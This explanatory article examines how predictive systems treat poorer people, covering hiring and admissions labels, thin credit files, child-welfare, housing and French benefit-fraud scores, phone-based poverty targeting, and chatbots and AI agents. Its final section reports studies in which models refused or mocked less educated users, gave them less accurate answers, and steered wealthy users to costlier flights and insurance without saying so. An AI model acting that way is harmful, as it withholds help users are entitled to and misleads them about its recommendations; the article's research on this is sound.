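Success in a job is less clearly defined than an A-level result, and employers see it only in people they have hired. A law firm that has rarely recruited from poor areas has little evidence of how such recruits would have done. The choice of target can add to the problem. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a hiring target that disadvantages people from immigrant families because they are poorer on average and live further from work. Punctuality would be such a target. A model that predicts it accurately would favour applicants who can afford to live near the office, even if others would do better work.

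Many systems learn from past human judgements instead. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how bias in such judgements reaches a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then raised men's scores by an average of b points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the altered scores. The model's input was a numerical summary of the text of each application, without a separate field for gender. To measure the bias, the researchers rewrote each application as a man's and as a woman's and compared the predicted scores. The expected difference was:

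bias = baseline + 2b × d

Even without the alterations, there was a small bias against men, with a baseline of −0.67. The rewriting changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by d = 0.912. If b is 1, the altered records favour men by two points, and the model favours them by −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.2 points. When b was 2.5 and the programme admitted the top fifth, almost no women got in.

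Removing names, pronouns and similar clues reduced the problem but did not solve it. Given one man's and one woman's application, a model could still tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Applications probably contain just as many clues to class, such as a school, a hobby or an unpaid internship. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels do more harm when other data reveal a person's group. In two datasets where such clues were weak, even the most heavily biased labels made no significant difference.

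To fix this, the researchers replaced the text summary with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, from calculus grades to the strength of recommendation letters. The resulting model had almost no gender bias and chose the students who were best qualified according to the original scores. Whether this would work for class is much less clear, because the measures include the rank of an applicant's previous university and the seniority of past jobs, both of which family money and contacts can improve. A list of criteria can stop a model from rewarding hobbies such as sailing, but the model will still reward prior advantage if rich applicants can meet the criteria more easily. No comparable experiment on class appears to exist, so the size of that effect in hiring or admissions is unknown.

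### When a proxy is defensible

A proxy is easiest to defend when it is close to the real aim. Cost is a sensible target for an insurer setting next year's budget. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was also a reasonable choice for care management, since the programmes exist partly to save money and most of the industry used it. They object that cost measured need badly for one group in particular. A proxy with large but random errors may be fairer than a more accurate one whose errors fall mostly on poor people.

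A designer can check for this before deployment by taking people with the same score and comparing them on a second measure of the real aim. A hospital, for example, could compare the blood pressure of patients from rich and poor neighbourhoods at each risk level. Testing only how well the model predicts its own target is not enough. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that both cost as a measure and the model itself would have passed a conventional validity test.

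Designers can also check a target by training the same model on several plausible ones, which takes little extra work if the data are already available. If the models are about equally useful but select very different people, as happened with chronic conditions and total cost, the designer needs to justify the choice of target. Designers should check the inputs too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Both are signs that a patient sees doctors often, and neither is relevant to preventing strokes. For a formula like Ofqual's, the designer could also work through individual cases, starting with the best student at a school with poor results, and decide what evidence that student could use to appeal.

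Even a better target than cost may have some of the same problem. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so a patient who cannot get to the clinic may appear healthy in the data, as well as having low medical costs.

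## What happens when records on poor people are too thin or too dense?

Hospital models may mistake gaps in a record for good health, but lenders usually treat gaps as a risk, so people who have seldom borrowed find it harder to get a loan. In welfare, the problem is often too much data. Poor families deal with benefit offices, public clinics and housing departments far more than rich families do, so governments hold long files on them, and a model can treat what is in them as a warning sign.

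### How a thin file leads to a refusal

A credit score predicts how likely an applicant is to stop repaying. If the applicant's own record contains little evidence, the best available guess leans on what happened to similar people. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × own record + (1 − w) × group mean

The weight w depends on how noisy the record is. If V is the variance of true risk within the group, and N is the variance of the random error in the record, then:

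w = V / (V + N)

Suppose two loan applicants each have a true default risk of 5%, and both their records indicate that figure. The average risk in their group is 12%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. One applicant has fifteen years of credit cards and car loans, so the weight on her own record, w, is 0.9, and her estimated risk is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 12, or 5.7%. She gets the loan. The other has a single store card, so w is only 0.3, and his estimated risk is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 12, or 9.9%. The lender turns him down.

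The lender need not be prejudiced to do this. Most people in that group whose thin records suggest a 5% risk are riskier than that, and a lender who trusted every such record would lose money. But the refused man can't easily prove he is different without first getting a loan.

The same arithmetic that hurts low-risk applicants with thin files in poor groups helps high-risk ones in well-off groups, where the average risk is lower. For example, an applicant with a thin file and a true risk of 10%, in a group that averages 6%, gets an estimate of 7.2% and is accepted.

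An American credit score pulls someone with a thin file towards the average for people with similar files, many of whom are poor. It does this without grouping people by income. Scores leave out income because of regulatory restrictions, and lenders consider it separately when they check whether an applicant can afford the payments.

### Noise and bias in American mortgage data

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much noisier credit scores are for poorer Americans. They linked credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 with property records, lenders' details and estimated incomes. They counted the bottom quarter of mortgage applicants by income as low-income, and examined how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default.

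Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. This is a rough substitute, because among people who did get a mortgage, only 42% of those who fell that far behind on other debts were also behind on the mortgage.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones.

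A biased score is wrong in a consistent direction, whereas a noisy one is too low for some people and too high for others. AUC depends only on the order in which a score ranks people. If a score rated every poor applicant 20 points too low, their order relative to one another would stay the same, and so would the AUC measured among them. A uniform bias of this kind therefore cannot explain the lower AUC for poor applicants.

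Scoring models may fit richer borrowers better because the training data contains more of them. To test this, the researchers trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each credit report. With their most accurate type of model, the AUC gap between income groups was 0.077. Training a separate model for each group reduced the gap to 0.074, and giving both groups equal weight reduced it to 0.076. A better algorithm, or more files of the same kind, would evidently do little to narrow it.

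The contents of the files mattered much more. Scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson called a file thin if the person had ever had fewer than nine accounts or had less than ten years of history. By that definition, about 69% of low-income applicants had thin files, compared with 33% of the rest. Low-income applicants were also more likely to have defaulted before, and scores are less accurate for people who have. Together, the length of the file, past defaults and whether the person had ever had a mortgage accounted for 53% of the accuracy gap between income groups.

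Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted, possibly because poorer people's earnings are less stable. A cleaner with a spotless credit record might miss a payment after losing a shift, and nothing in the record would have indicated that risk.

### How much fairer would precise scores be?

To find out how the noise harms people, Blattner and Nelson built a model of the mortgage market and changed the information available to lenders. The table shows the share of applicants approved.

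| Information available to lenders | Higher income | Low income | Gap (points) | Non-minority | Minority | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 53.5% | 35.7% | 17.8 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 17.1 |
| Equally precise scores for both groups | 53.5% | 36.5% | 17.0 | 54.5% | 45.4% | 9.1 |
| Credit score only | 52.9% | 33.7% | 19.2 | 53.6% | 37.4% | 16.2 |

Equally precise credit scores would remove about half of the approval gap for ethnic minorities but less than a twentieth of the gap for poor people, so Blattner and Nelson's headline conclusion, that equal precision would halve the gap for disadvantaged groups, holds only for minorities. The results differ because, in their model's estimates, the random error in scores is typically 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants, but only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants. Low-income applicants'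 true risks are also higher on average and closer together, and people with similar risks are hard to rank even with a good score. The AUC gap between rich and poor therefore makes noise look like a larger part of the problem than it is.

Better information can also hurt people. When scores for low-income applicants became more precise in the simulation, the share of approved applicants who were bad risks fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, but the share of refused applicants who were good risks rose from 6.2% to 8.6%.

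Some evidence suggests that lenders do not also hold poorer applicants to a stricter standard. American banks lend more freely in poorer areas just before regulators examine their record there, and researchers used the extra loans to estimate how often borrowers who barely qualify default. If lenders were stricter with poor applicants, poor borrowers who barely qualified should default less often than richer ones who did. They defaulted more often, at 13.8% against 4.3%. However, the estimate for poor borrowers is imprecise, and the researchers advise more caution about their low-income results than about their results on minorities.

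### Whether other records would fill the gap

Since the problem is mainly in the files, lenders and regulators have looked for other evidence that a person pays on time, such as rent, bills and bank transactions. The results so far depend on the kind of record. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation, lenders who had only the credit score made worse decisions about poor applicants. The share of refused low-income applicants who were good risks rose from 6.2% to 12.6%. The missing information included debts relative to income, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and what staff had learned from dealing with the applicant.

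Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans to their models, but the accuracy gap did not shrink. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers repay within weeks. Many payday lenders don't report to the main credit bureaus, so Blattner and Nelson obtained the records from a specialist bureau. The gap may have persisted because, according to earlier research they cite, people who take payday loans also tend to be behind on their ordinary debts, so the extra records repeat what the lender already knows.

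Bank-account data look more promising, because most people with an account use it to receive wages and pay bills even if they have never borrowed. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, examined six lenders that used such data and reported in 2019 that the data helped predict default, often among people with similar conventional credit scores. People paid in cash would gain little from this.

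Rent is the largest regular payment many poor households make, so ten years of on-time rent is good evidence that a tenant pays reliably. But a lender who can see on-time payments can usually see late ones too, so a tenant who withheld a month's rent over a broken boiler might go from having a thin credit file to having a bad one.

Blattner and Nelson think thin files may perpetuate themselves. A person whom lenders refuse can't build a credit history, so their next score is noisy too.

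### Child-welfare scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has plenty of data on its poorer residents. In 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child-welfare hotline. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker must decide whether to send an investigator. The worker enters details of the family, and the tool combines them with government records to produce a risk score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the county's database links 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and county jail bookings.

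The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care, which *AI Mismatches* (2025) identifies as a proxy for long-term maltreatment. Call workers decide which cases to investigate, but the county's guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate those with the highest scores.

A mother treated for depression at a county-funded clinic has a treatment record in the database, while a mother who pays a private therapist does not. If children of the clinic's patients have entered foster care more often than other children, the first mother's attendance can raise her score, even if she is no more likely than the second to harm her child. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool mistakes signs of poverty for signs of bad parenting, because better-off families buy therapy, childcare and addiction treatment privately and leave no record.

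Other features of the system can make this worse. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes how designers combined risk scores by household, so a parent can be labelled risky because of a relative in the same home. Contact with child protection is also an input, so an investigation that finds nothing may still leave a record that affects the score after the next call.

Before the county adopted the tool, call workers already had access to these records, which run to hundreds of items for a single referral. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that workers found it hard to use so much information systematically, and the county wanted one score that summarised it. If a hurried worker would otherwise notice a jail booking and overlook three quiet years since, a consistent summary might be fairer to the family. The tool's creators also argue that using records of benefit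 use may be justified because they improve predictions. Gerchick and colleagues, in a 2023 critique cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems*, reply that putting accuracy ahead of the risk of extra scrutiny for poor families is a value judgement, and that others might reasonably choose differently.

Before launch, the county had the researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analyse the ethics of the tool, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The county later commissioned an independent evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who reported in 2019 that the tool helped staff identify more of the children who needed intervention without increasing the share of children the county investigated.

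Call workers sometimes override the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that workers were less likely to follow those than correct ones. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a study in which workers reduced the racial bias in the tool's recommendations by overriding them. Human judgement can therefore correct some errors, although these findings concern faulty scores and race, not income.

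None of these results fully answers Eubanks's criticism, because the available measures of success are largely the agency's own later actions, such as opening a case or removing a child. *AI Mismatches* warns that the historical data contain welfare workers' biases, which may disadvantage poor families. A fairer test would compare the scores with a measure of harm to children that doesn't depend on the agency, such as injuries treated in hospital.

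US Justice Department lawyers reportedly considered whether the tool discriminated against disabled people, since it used records of disability-related benefits.

### When a long file helps

The effect of a dense record depends on what a high score leads to. Allegheny County runs a second model, Hello Baby, on much the same kind of administrative data. The county uses it to identify families with newborns who might need support and to offer them information and services. If a family's score is mistakenly high, the family gets an unnecessary offer of help, which it can decline. *AI Mismatches* therefore argues that Hello Baby can tolerate moderate accuracy better than the hotline tool can.

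The county's housing score reverses the disadvantage. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which staff use to decide which homeless people need housing most. An earlier method relied on interviews, but this one uses records from jails, courts, child welfare, health services and homeless shelters. Three models each give a score from 1 to 20, and the county combines these into a final score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.

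Here a long record can move someone up the queue. A man who has slept in his car for a year and avoided every public service, or who arrived from another state last month, may look less needy than he is. The interview would at least have let him explain his situation.

### The French family-benefits score

France's family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), uses a score to choose which households to check for incorrect payments. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group suing to stop the system, reports that the agency analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores every month. According to the group, low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum-income benefit or disability benefits all raise the score.

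In 2021, high scores triggered 254,158 checks, covering about 1.9% of households that received benefits. Inspectors see a list of files ranked by score, though the agency says they do not see the scores themselves. They check almost all the files in the top 1%, according to minutes of the agency's ethics committee from November 2025.

Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code on 15 January. It had earlier refused to disclose the code of the version in use at the time. The published files give the weight of each input, so anyone can calculate an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 for unemployment would mean that being unemployed doubles the odds of an incorrect payment, other inputs being equal. A 10% chance would rise to about 18%.

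Even after publication, the two sides disagree about what the figures mean. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the claimants' brief to the court, cites Cnaf's own study of all recipients in 2024. People on the minimum-income benefit, in-work benefit and housing aid were over-represented in the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models. Cnaf disputes that its study is reliable enough to prove discrimination. But it told the court that the targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones, and to affect households with no income at all less.

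That last detail suggests an explanation other than hostility to the poor: families with low, irregular wages may really have more incorrect payments because the rules require them to report more. A family with no earnings has nothing to misreport, whereas a mother whose supermarket hours change each month must keep updating the declared income on which her benefits depend. A model that predicts errors accurately would then send inspectors to the people with the most complicated claims, whether or not they had been dishonest.

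Cnaf says the score helps it pay people the right amount. It points out that checks also uncover money it owes claimants, and that the score's inputs are facts it needs to calculate benefits anyway. The claimants reply that using a fact to calculate a payment is different from using it to choose whom to inspect. Some form of checking is also in claimants' own interest, because fraud undermines equal treatment among the people the system insures, as France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits (2026), observes. But the ombudsman told the court in October 2025 that the score was discriminatory, according to La Quadrature du Net.

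Random selection would give every household the same chance of a check, though it would probably find fewer errors for the same effort. Cnaf's ethics committee heard in November 2025 that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. A modest random sample would also help the agency, because a model that learns from past checks is trained on little data about the kinds of household inspectors have rarely visited.

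Fifteen organisations brought the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more had joined by January 2026. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in the spring. The court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026.

### Finding the poor from satellites and phone records

Aid programmes often have no up-to-date record of who is poor. When Covid-19 reached Togo, the government had no conventional data for deciding who should get emergency cash. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes how it chose recipients. Officials used satellite images to identify the poorest districts. Researchers then surveyed a sample of people about their living standards and trained a model to predict their answers from their phone records. They applied the model to other subscribers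 in those districts, and the government sent money to the phones of those the model predicted to be poorest.

In a 2022 evaluation by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, published in *Nature*, phone-based selection wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than selection by location alone. The phone model would have made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that use a complete national register of households, but Togo had no such register.

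Phone records performed moderately well in Afghanistan too. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that a phone-based model identified ultra-poor households with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for a survey of their possessions and 0.71 for a survey of their consumption. An AUC of 0.68 means the model would rank an ultra-poor household as poorer than one that was not ultra-poor about two times in three. The surveys did only a little better and are far more expensive.

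People without phones do not appear in phone data, and they are likely to be among the poorest. Shared phones also cause errors. If a grandmother borrows her son's phone, the model estimates one standard of living for both.

The poverty estimates are pulled towards the average, just as a score based on a thin credit file is. Satellite images give only a noisy indication of how people live, so a model trained to keep its average error small tends to rate the poorest places as richer than they are and the richest as poorer. If people in a village live on $1.50 a day in a country where the average is $4, then with w at 0.5 the estimate for the village is 0.5 × 1.50 + 0.5 × 4, or $2.75, and a programme for places below $2.50 would miss it.

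If the pull is equally strong everywhere, the order of the villages stays roughly the same, and a government that only wants to find the poorest hundred districts, as Togo did, is little affected. The order can change when some places are harder to assess than others. Suppose a second village has $2.20 a day and clearer evidence, with w at 0.9. Its estimate is $2.38, so it would get aid ahead of the poorer village. This worry is realistic because Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), cited in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), found differences between urban and rural areas in satellite-based poverty maps that affected the policies built on them.

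*Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* used simulations with the Togolese data to test ways of improving the estimates by choosing extra survey respondents from groups for whom the model was uncertain or inaccurate. None of these strategies beat picking respondents at random. As with American credit files, the estimates may be limited by how much information the records contain about each person, which no choice of training sample can change.

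## Do chatbots and AI agents treat richer and poorer users differently?

Chatbot users themselves provide evidence of their finances when they mention a job, ask about a debt or connect an email account, whereas lenders and benefit agencies score people from files that those people rarely see. Using this evidence can help a chatbot give better advice. For example, a tenant on a low income who asks how to keep a flat warm needs different suggestions from a homeowner with £20,000 to spend. Factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, have the same correct answer for both users, so they are a clearer test of unequal treatment than requests for advice.

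### Factual answers in 2024

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B the same multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user before each question, and compared the results. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

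The biographies varied education and English proficiency separately. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers. The results on SciQ were weaker. Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, but GPT-4's small drop was not statistically significant, and Llama 3's was only marginally significant, for users who were also non-native speakers. Overall, accuracy dropped most for less educated users who were also non-native speakers.

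The researchers also tested the models with biographies of poorly educated people from the United States, Iran and China. All three models were less accurate on SciQ with these biographies, so low education could reduce accuracy even for American users. Among highly educated users, nationality made almost no difference to how GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than anyone else. The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. In one reply, Claude told the user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

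Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so it did not lack the knowledge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught it to avoid answering people it might mislead. They did not test this explanation.

An LLM wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that LLMs caricature the people they describe. Only the biographies of the highly educated users from the three countries came from real PhD students. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, and *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that explicit statements about a user produce more bias than subtler cues do. The drop in accuracy for real users with little schooling was therefore probably smaller than the one measured in the study.

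### Tests on newer models

The team presented this work at a conference in January 2026, according to MIT News, but the models it tested date from 2024. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a retest, and it also put descriptions of the user before factual questions. It varied the user's apparent reading level for three Claude models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for an older model and its successor.

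| Questions | Claude 3 Sonnet, no description | Basic reader | Advanced reader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no description | Basic reader | Advanced reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 12.2 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 40.2 | 31.0 | 40.8 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 31.2 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 54.7 | 48.5 | 53.8 |
| Checking tables (TabFact) | 80.6 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
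| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.6 |

When the user seemed to be a basic reader, the older model scored nine points lower on biomedical questions and the newer one scored two points lower. The newer model still scored six points lower on advanced science. A third model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no significant differences between reading levels.

These results are only a rough guide to how models treat adults with little education. One of the basic readers was "a young student who likes learning about famous doctors", presumably a child. The researchers also instructed the models to act as objective question-answering assistants. In an earlier comparison that used descriptions unrelated to the question, this instruction cut the change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA from 22% to 0.3%.

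Irrelevant personal details can also confuse models when the details have nothing to do with class. One model wouldn't tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece's) because it mistook the question for a request to help with a crime. In another reply, a model told a Colombian swimmer that a question about the inventor of the hovercraft was unrelated to swimming. Such confusion may explain some of the lost accuracy in the 2024 study, but it doesn't explain the condescension, which was almost entirely confined to less educated users.

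Refusals have become rare in at least one related setting. *HealMed* (2026) asked models medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, while the older GPT-4o refused 2% of the Zulu questions. The test compared languages, not levels of schooling.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether 34 models that anyone can download give better answers to requests written in more proficient English. They took real requests in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had an LLM translate them into English of varying quality. They rated each translation from 1 to 4 on features such as content, vocabulary and spelling. Each extra point on a feature was associated with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points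 higher.

Part of that gap may not be unfair. A low score for content means that a request is vague or poorly developed, which gives a model less information. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with worse answers. English proficiency is also a poor measure of class, because a surgeon in China may write less fluent English than a school-leaver in Britain. A separate test would be needed to show whether native speakers with little schooling get worse answers because of how they write.

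### Names and past conversations

Users often reveal their status without stating it. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) used Chilean names, which can suggest a person's class. They combined first names with 30 high-status and 29 low-status surnames to make 118 male and female profiles. Each prompt, in Spanish, consisted of "My name is", the name, and a request for advice in one of nine areas. The requests had the same wording for every profile.

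Overall, the differences between high- and low-status users were small and mostly not significant. The clearest ones were in GPT-4o mini's advice on employment. The researchers reported them as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

d = (mean for high status − mean for low status) / standard deviation

Answers to high-status users were more positive in sentiment (d = 0.48). If sentiment has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a randomly chosen answer to a high-status user would be more positive than one to a low-status user about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Another LLM rated the answers to high-status users as more helpful (d = 0.26, or about 57% by the same comparison). Low-status users got more hedges, such as "perhaps", and more words that express certainty. The researchers consider this style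 patronising, though an increase in both kinds of word is hard to interpret.

The other two models did not follow this pattern. Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards low-status users (d = −0.37), and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in sentiment, hedging or expressions of certainty. Abeliuk and colleagues' conclusion that status reliably triggers different treatment is therefore too strong. The researchers also made many comparisons across areas, models and measures without correcting for all of them together, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. They point out that the names carry ethnic as well as class associations.

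*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examined how chat history affects the salaries that models recommend to users. A Llama model recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job hunting. A cleaner who once asked for cheap hotels could therefore get a lower salary suggestion later, even if she never mentioned her income. The models were poor at working out users' backgrounds from the chat histories, so they may have been responding to the topics themselves. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

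Chatbots with a memory feature may store a profile of the user. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models the same emotional scenarios with different stored profiles, and found that the models interpreted them differently for advantaged and disadvantaged users.

### Flights, insurance and PhD programmes

An AI agent is a model that uses tools and personal data to carry out tasks for someone, such as finding a flight. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recommend more expensive options to people who appear rich. They created three fixed catalogues of 200 options each: flights between Denver and Chicago costing $91 to $883, Colorado health insurance plans costing $85 to $1,350 a month, and computer science PhD programmes with yearly net costs from minus $20,000 (meaning the student receives money) to $61,000.

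The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, with every combination of five two-way traits:

- finances: high net worth or living from one pay cheque to the next
- employment: a senior professional or an hourly worker
- health: no chronic condition or at least one
- life events: a stable life or a recent disruption
- neighbourhood: high-income or low-income

Sixteen users were wealthy and 16 were poor. The other four traits were equally common in both groups, so a wealthy Alex could be an hourly worker in a poor neighbourhood.

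Each Alex made the same requests, which contained no hint of wealth. Four kinds of request (no preference, cheapest, best quality, or a fixed limit) and five opening sentences made 20 combinations. The researchers ran all 20 for each user with 13 models, three catalogues and 13 ways of giving the agent personal information, for a total of 324,480 trials. A comparison with no personal information brought the total to about 325,000.

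In the main test, the agent could look up all five traits with a tool. Nothing required it to do so, but 11 of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 93% of trials. The agent searched the catalogue and recommended five options, and the researchers averaged their prices. They defined the discrimination gap as:

Δ = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users

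If the two groups' flights averaged $320 and $200, the gap would be $120. The table shows the measured gaps. A dash means too many of the model's answers included options or prices that were not in the catalogue.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
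| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

Eight of the 13 models showed a statistically significant gap in every catalogue with enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, with an average d of 0.85. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps, since GPT-5.5 had a smaller one than GPT-5. Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model, looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, which may explain its small flight and insurance gaps. But GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of trials and still had a flight gap of only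 $13, so an agent can read this information without acting on it much.

### Who gets the different treatment?

Agents could produce a gap of this kind by steering rich people towards expensive options, poor people towards cheap ones, or both. Priyanshu and colleagues measured each effect by comparing each group with the trials in which the agent had no information about the user. On average, personal information raised the price of the recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users.

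Suppose an agent with no personal information recommends flights averaging $250. With those average changes, a wealthy Alex would get flights averaging $335 and a poor Alex $199. The gap is $136, and the $85 increase for the wealthy user accounts for about 63% of it. For insurance, the wealthy user's recommendations rose by $172 a month and the poor user's fell by $14, though the $14 drop is small enough to be due to chance.

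The difference was greatest when users stated no preference. Compared with recommendations for anonymous users, those for wealthy users then rose by 35.9 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking, or about 72 places out of 200, while those for poor users fell by 2.4 points, or about five places. PhD programmes were an exception, where recommendations for poor users moved more.

### Asking for the cheapest option

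When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. Wealthy people may well prefer a direct flight or a better seat, which could justify a higher price if they had not asked for the cheapest flight. The gap on the same request was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20), so the most serious finding applies mainly to one older model.

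The paper's discussion describes the $208 as the extra cost over the cheapest option, but it is the difference between what rich and poor users were offered. Each figure is also an average of five recommendations, so a wealthy user's list might still have included a cheap ticket. But the agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else, so a user who trusted the list would not have known to look further.

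Setting a price limit reduced the gap more than asking for the "cheapest" flight. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers think agents may interpret "cheapest" relative to what a user seems able to afford comfortably, whereas a number leaves little room for interpretation. Asking for the most comfortable flight raised prices for both groups but did not remove the gap.

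### Blocking access to personal information

To test whether users could avoid this steering by withholding some of their data, the researchers blocked one trait at a time and left the other four available. The table shows the resulting gaps for two of the models.

| Blocked trait | Opus 4.8, flights | Opus 4.8, insurance | GPT-5.5, flights | GPT-5.5, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $198 | $284 | $92 | $122 |
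| Finances | $4 | −$9 | −$1 | −$14 |
| Employment | $224 | $317 | $123 | $171 |
| Health | $176 | $323 | $88 | $126 |
| Life events | $214 | $287 | $96 | $124 |
| Neighbourhood | $214 | $317 | $99 | $131 |

Blocking financial information almost eliminated the gap, while blocking employment information widened it, by 40% for GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that agents make up for the missing information by relying on other signs of wealth, but the experiment's design offers a simpler explanation.

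Suppose an agent rates users' spending power from 0 to 1 by averaging a score for finances and a score for employment, and recommends plans costing an extra $300 a month to users with a rating of 1. Half the wealthy users are executives, who are rated 1, and half are hourly workers, who are rated 0.5, so wealthy users average 0.75. The same calculation gives poor users an average of 0.25. This 0.5 difference produces a $150 gap in the average monthly cost of the plans recommended to the two groups.

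If the agent can't see users' jobs, it rates every wealthy user 1 and every poor user 0, and the gap doubles to $300. The gap grows because the agent has lost the job information that made some wealthy users look poorer, not because it has worked around the restriction. If the agent can't see users' finances, it rates them by job alone. Both groups average 0.5 and the gap is zero, but the agent still recommends more expensive plans to executives than to hourly workers.

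Blocking financial information was therefore bound to remove the measured gap, because the users' other traits were unrelated to their wealth. In real life, executives tend to be richer than hourly workers, so an agent that based its recommendations on users' jobs would still recommend more expensive options to richer people. The experiment doesn't show how large the remaining gap would be.

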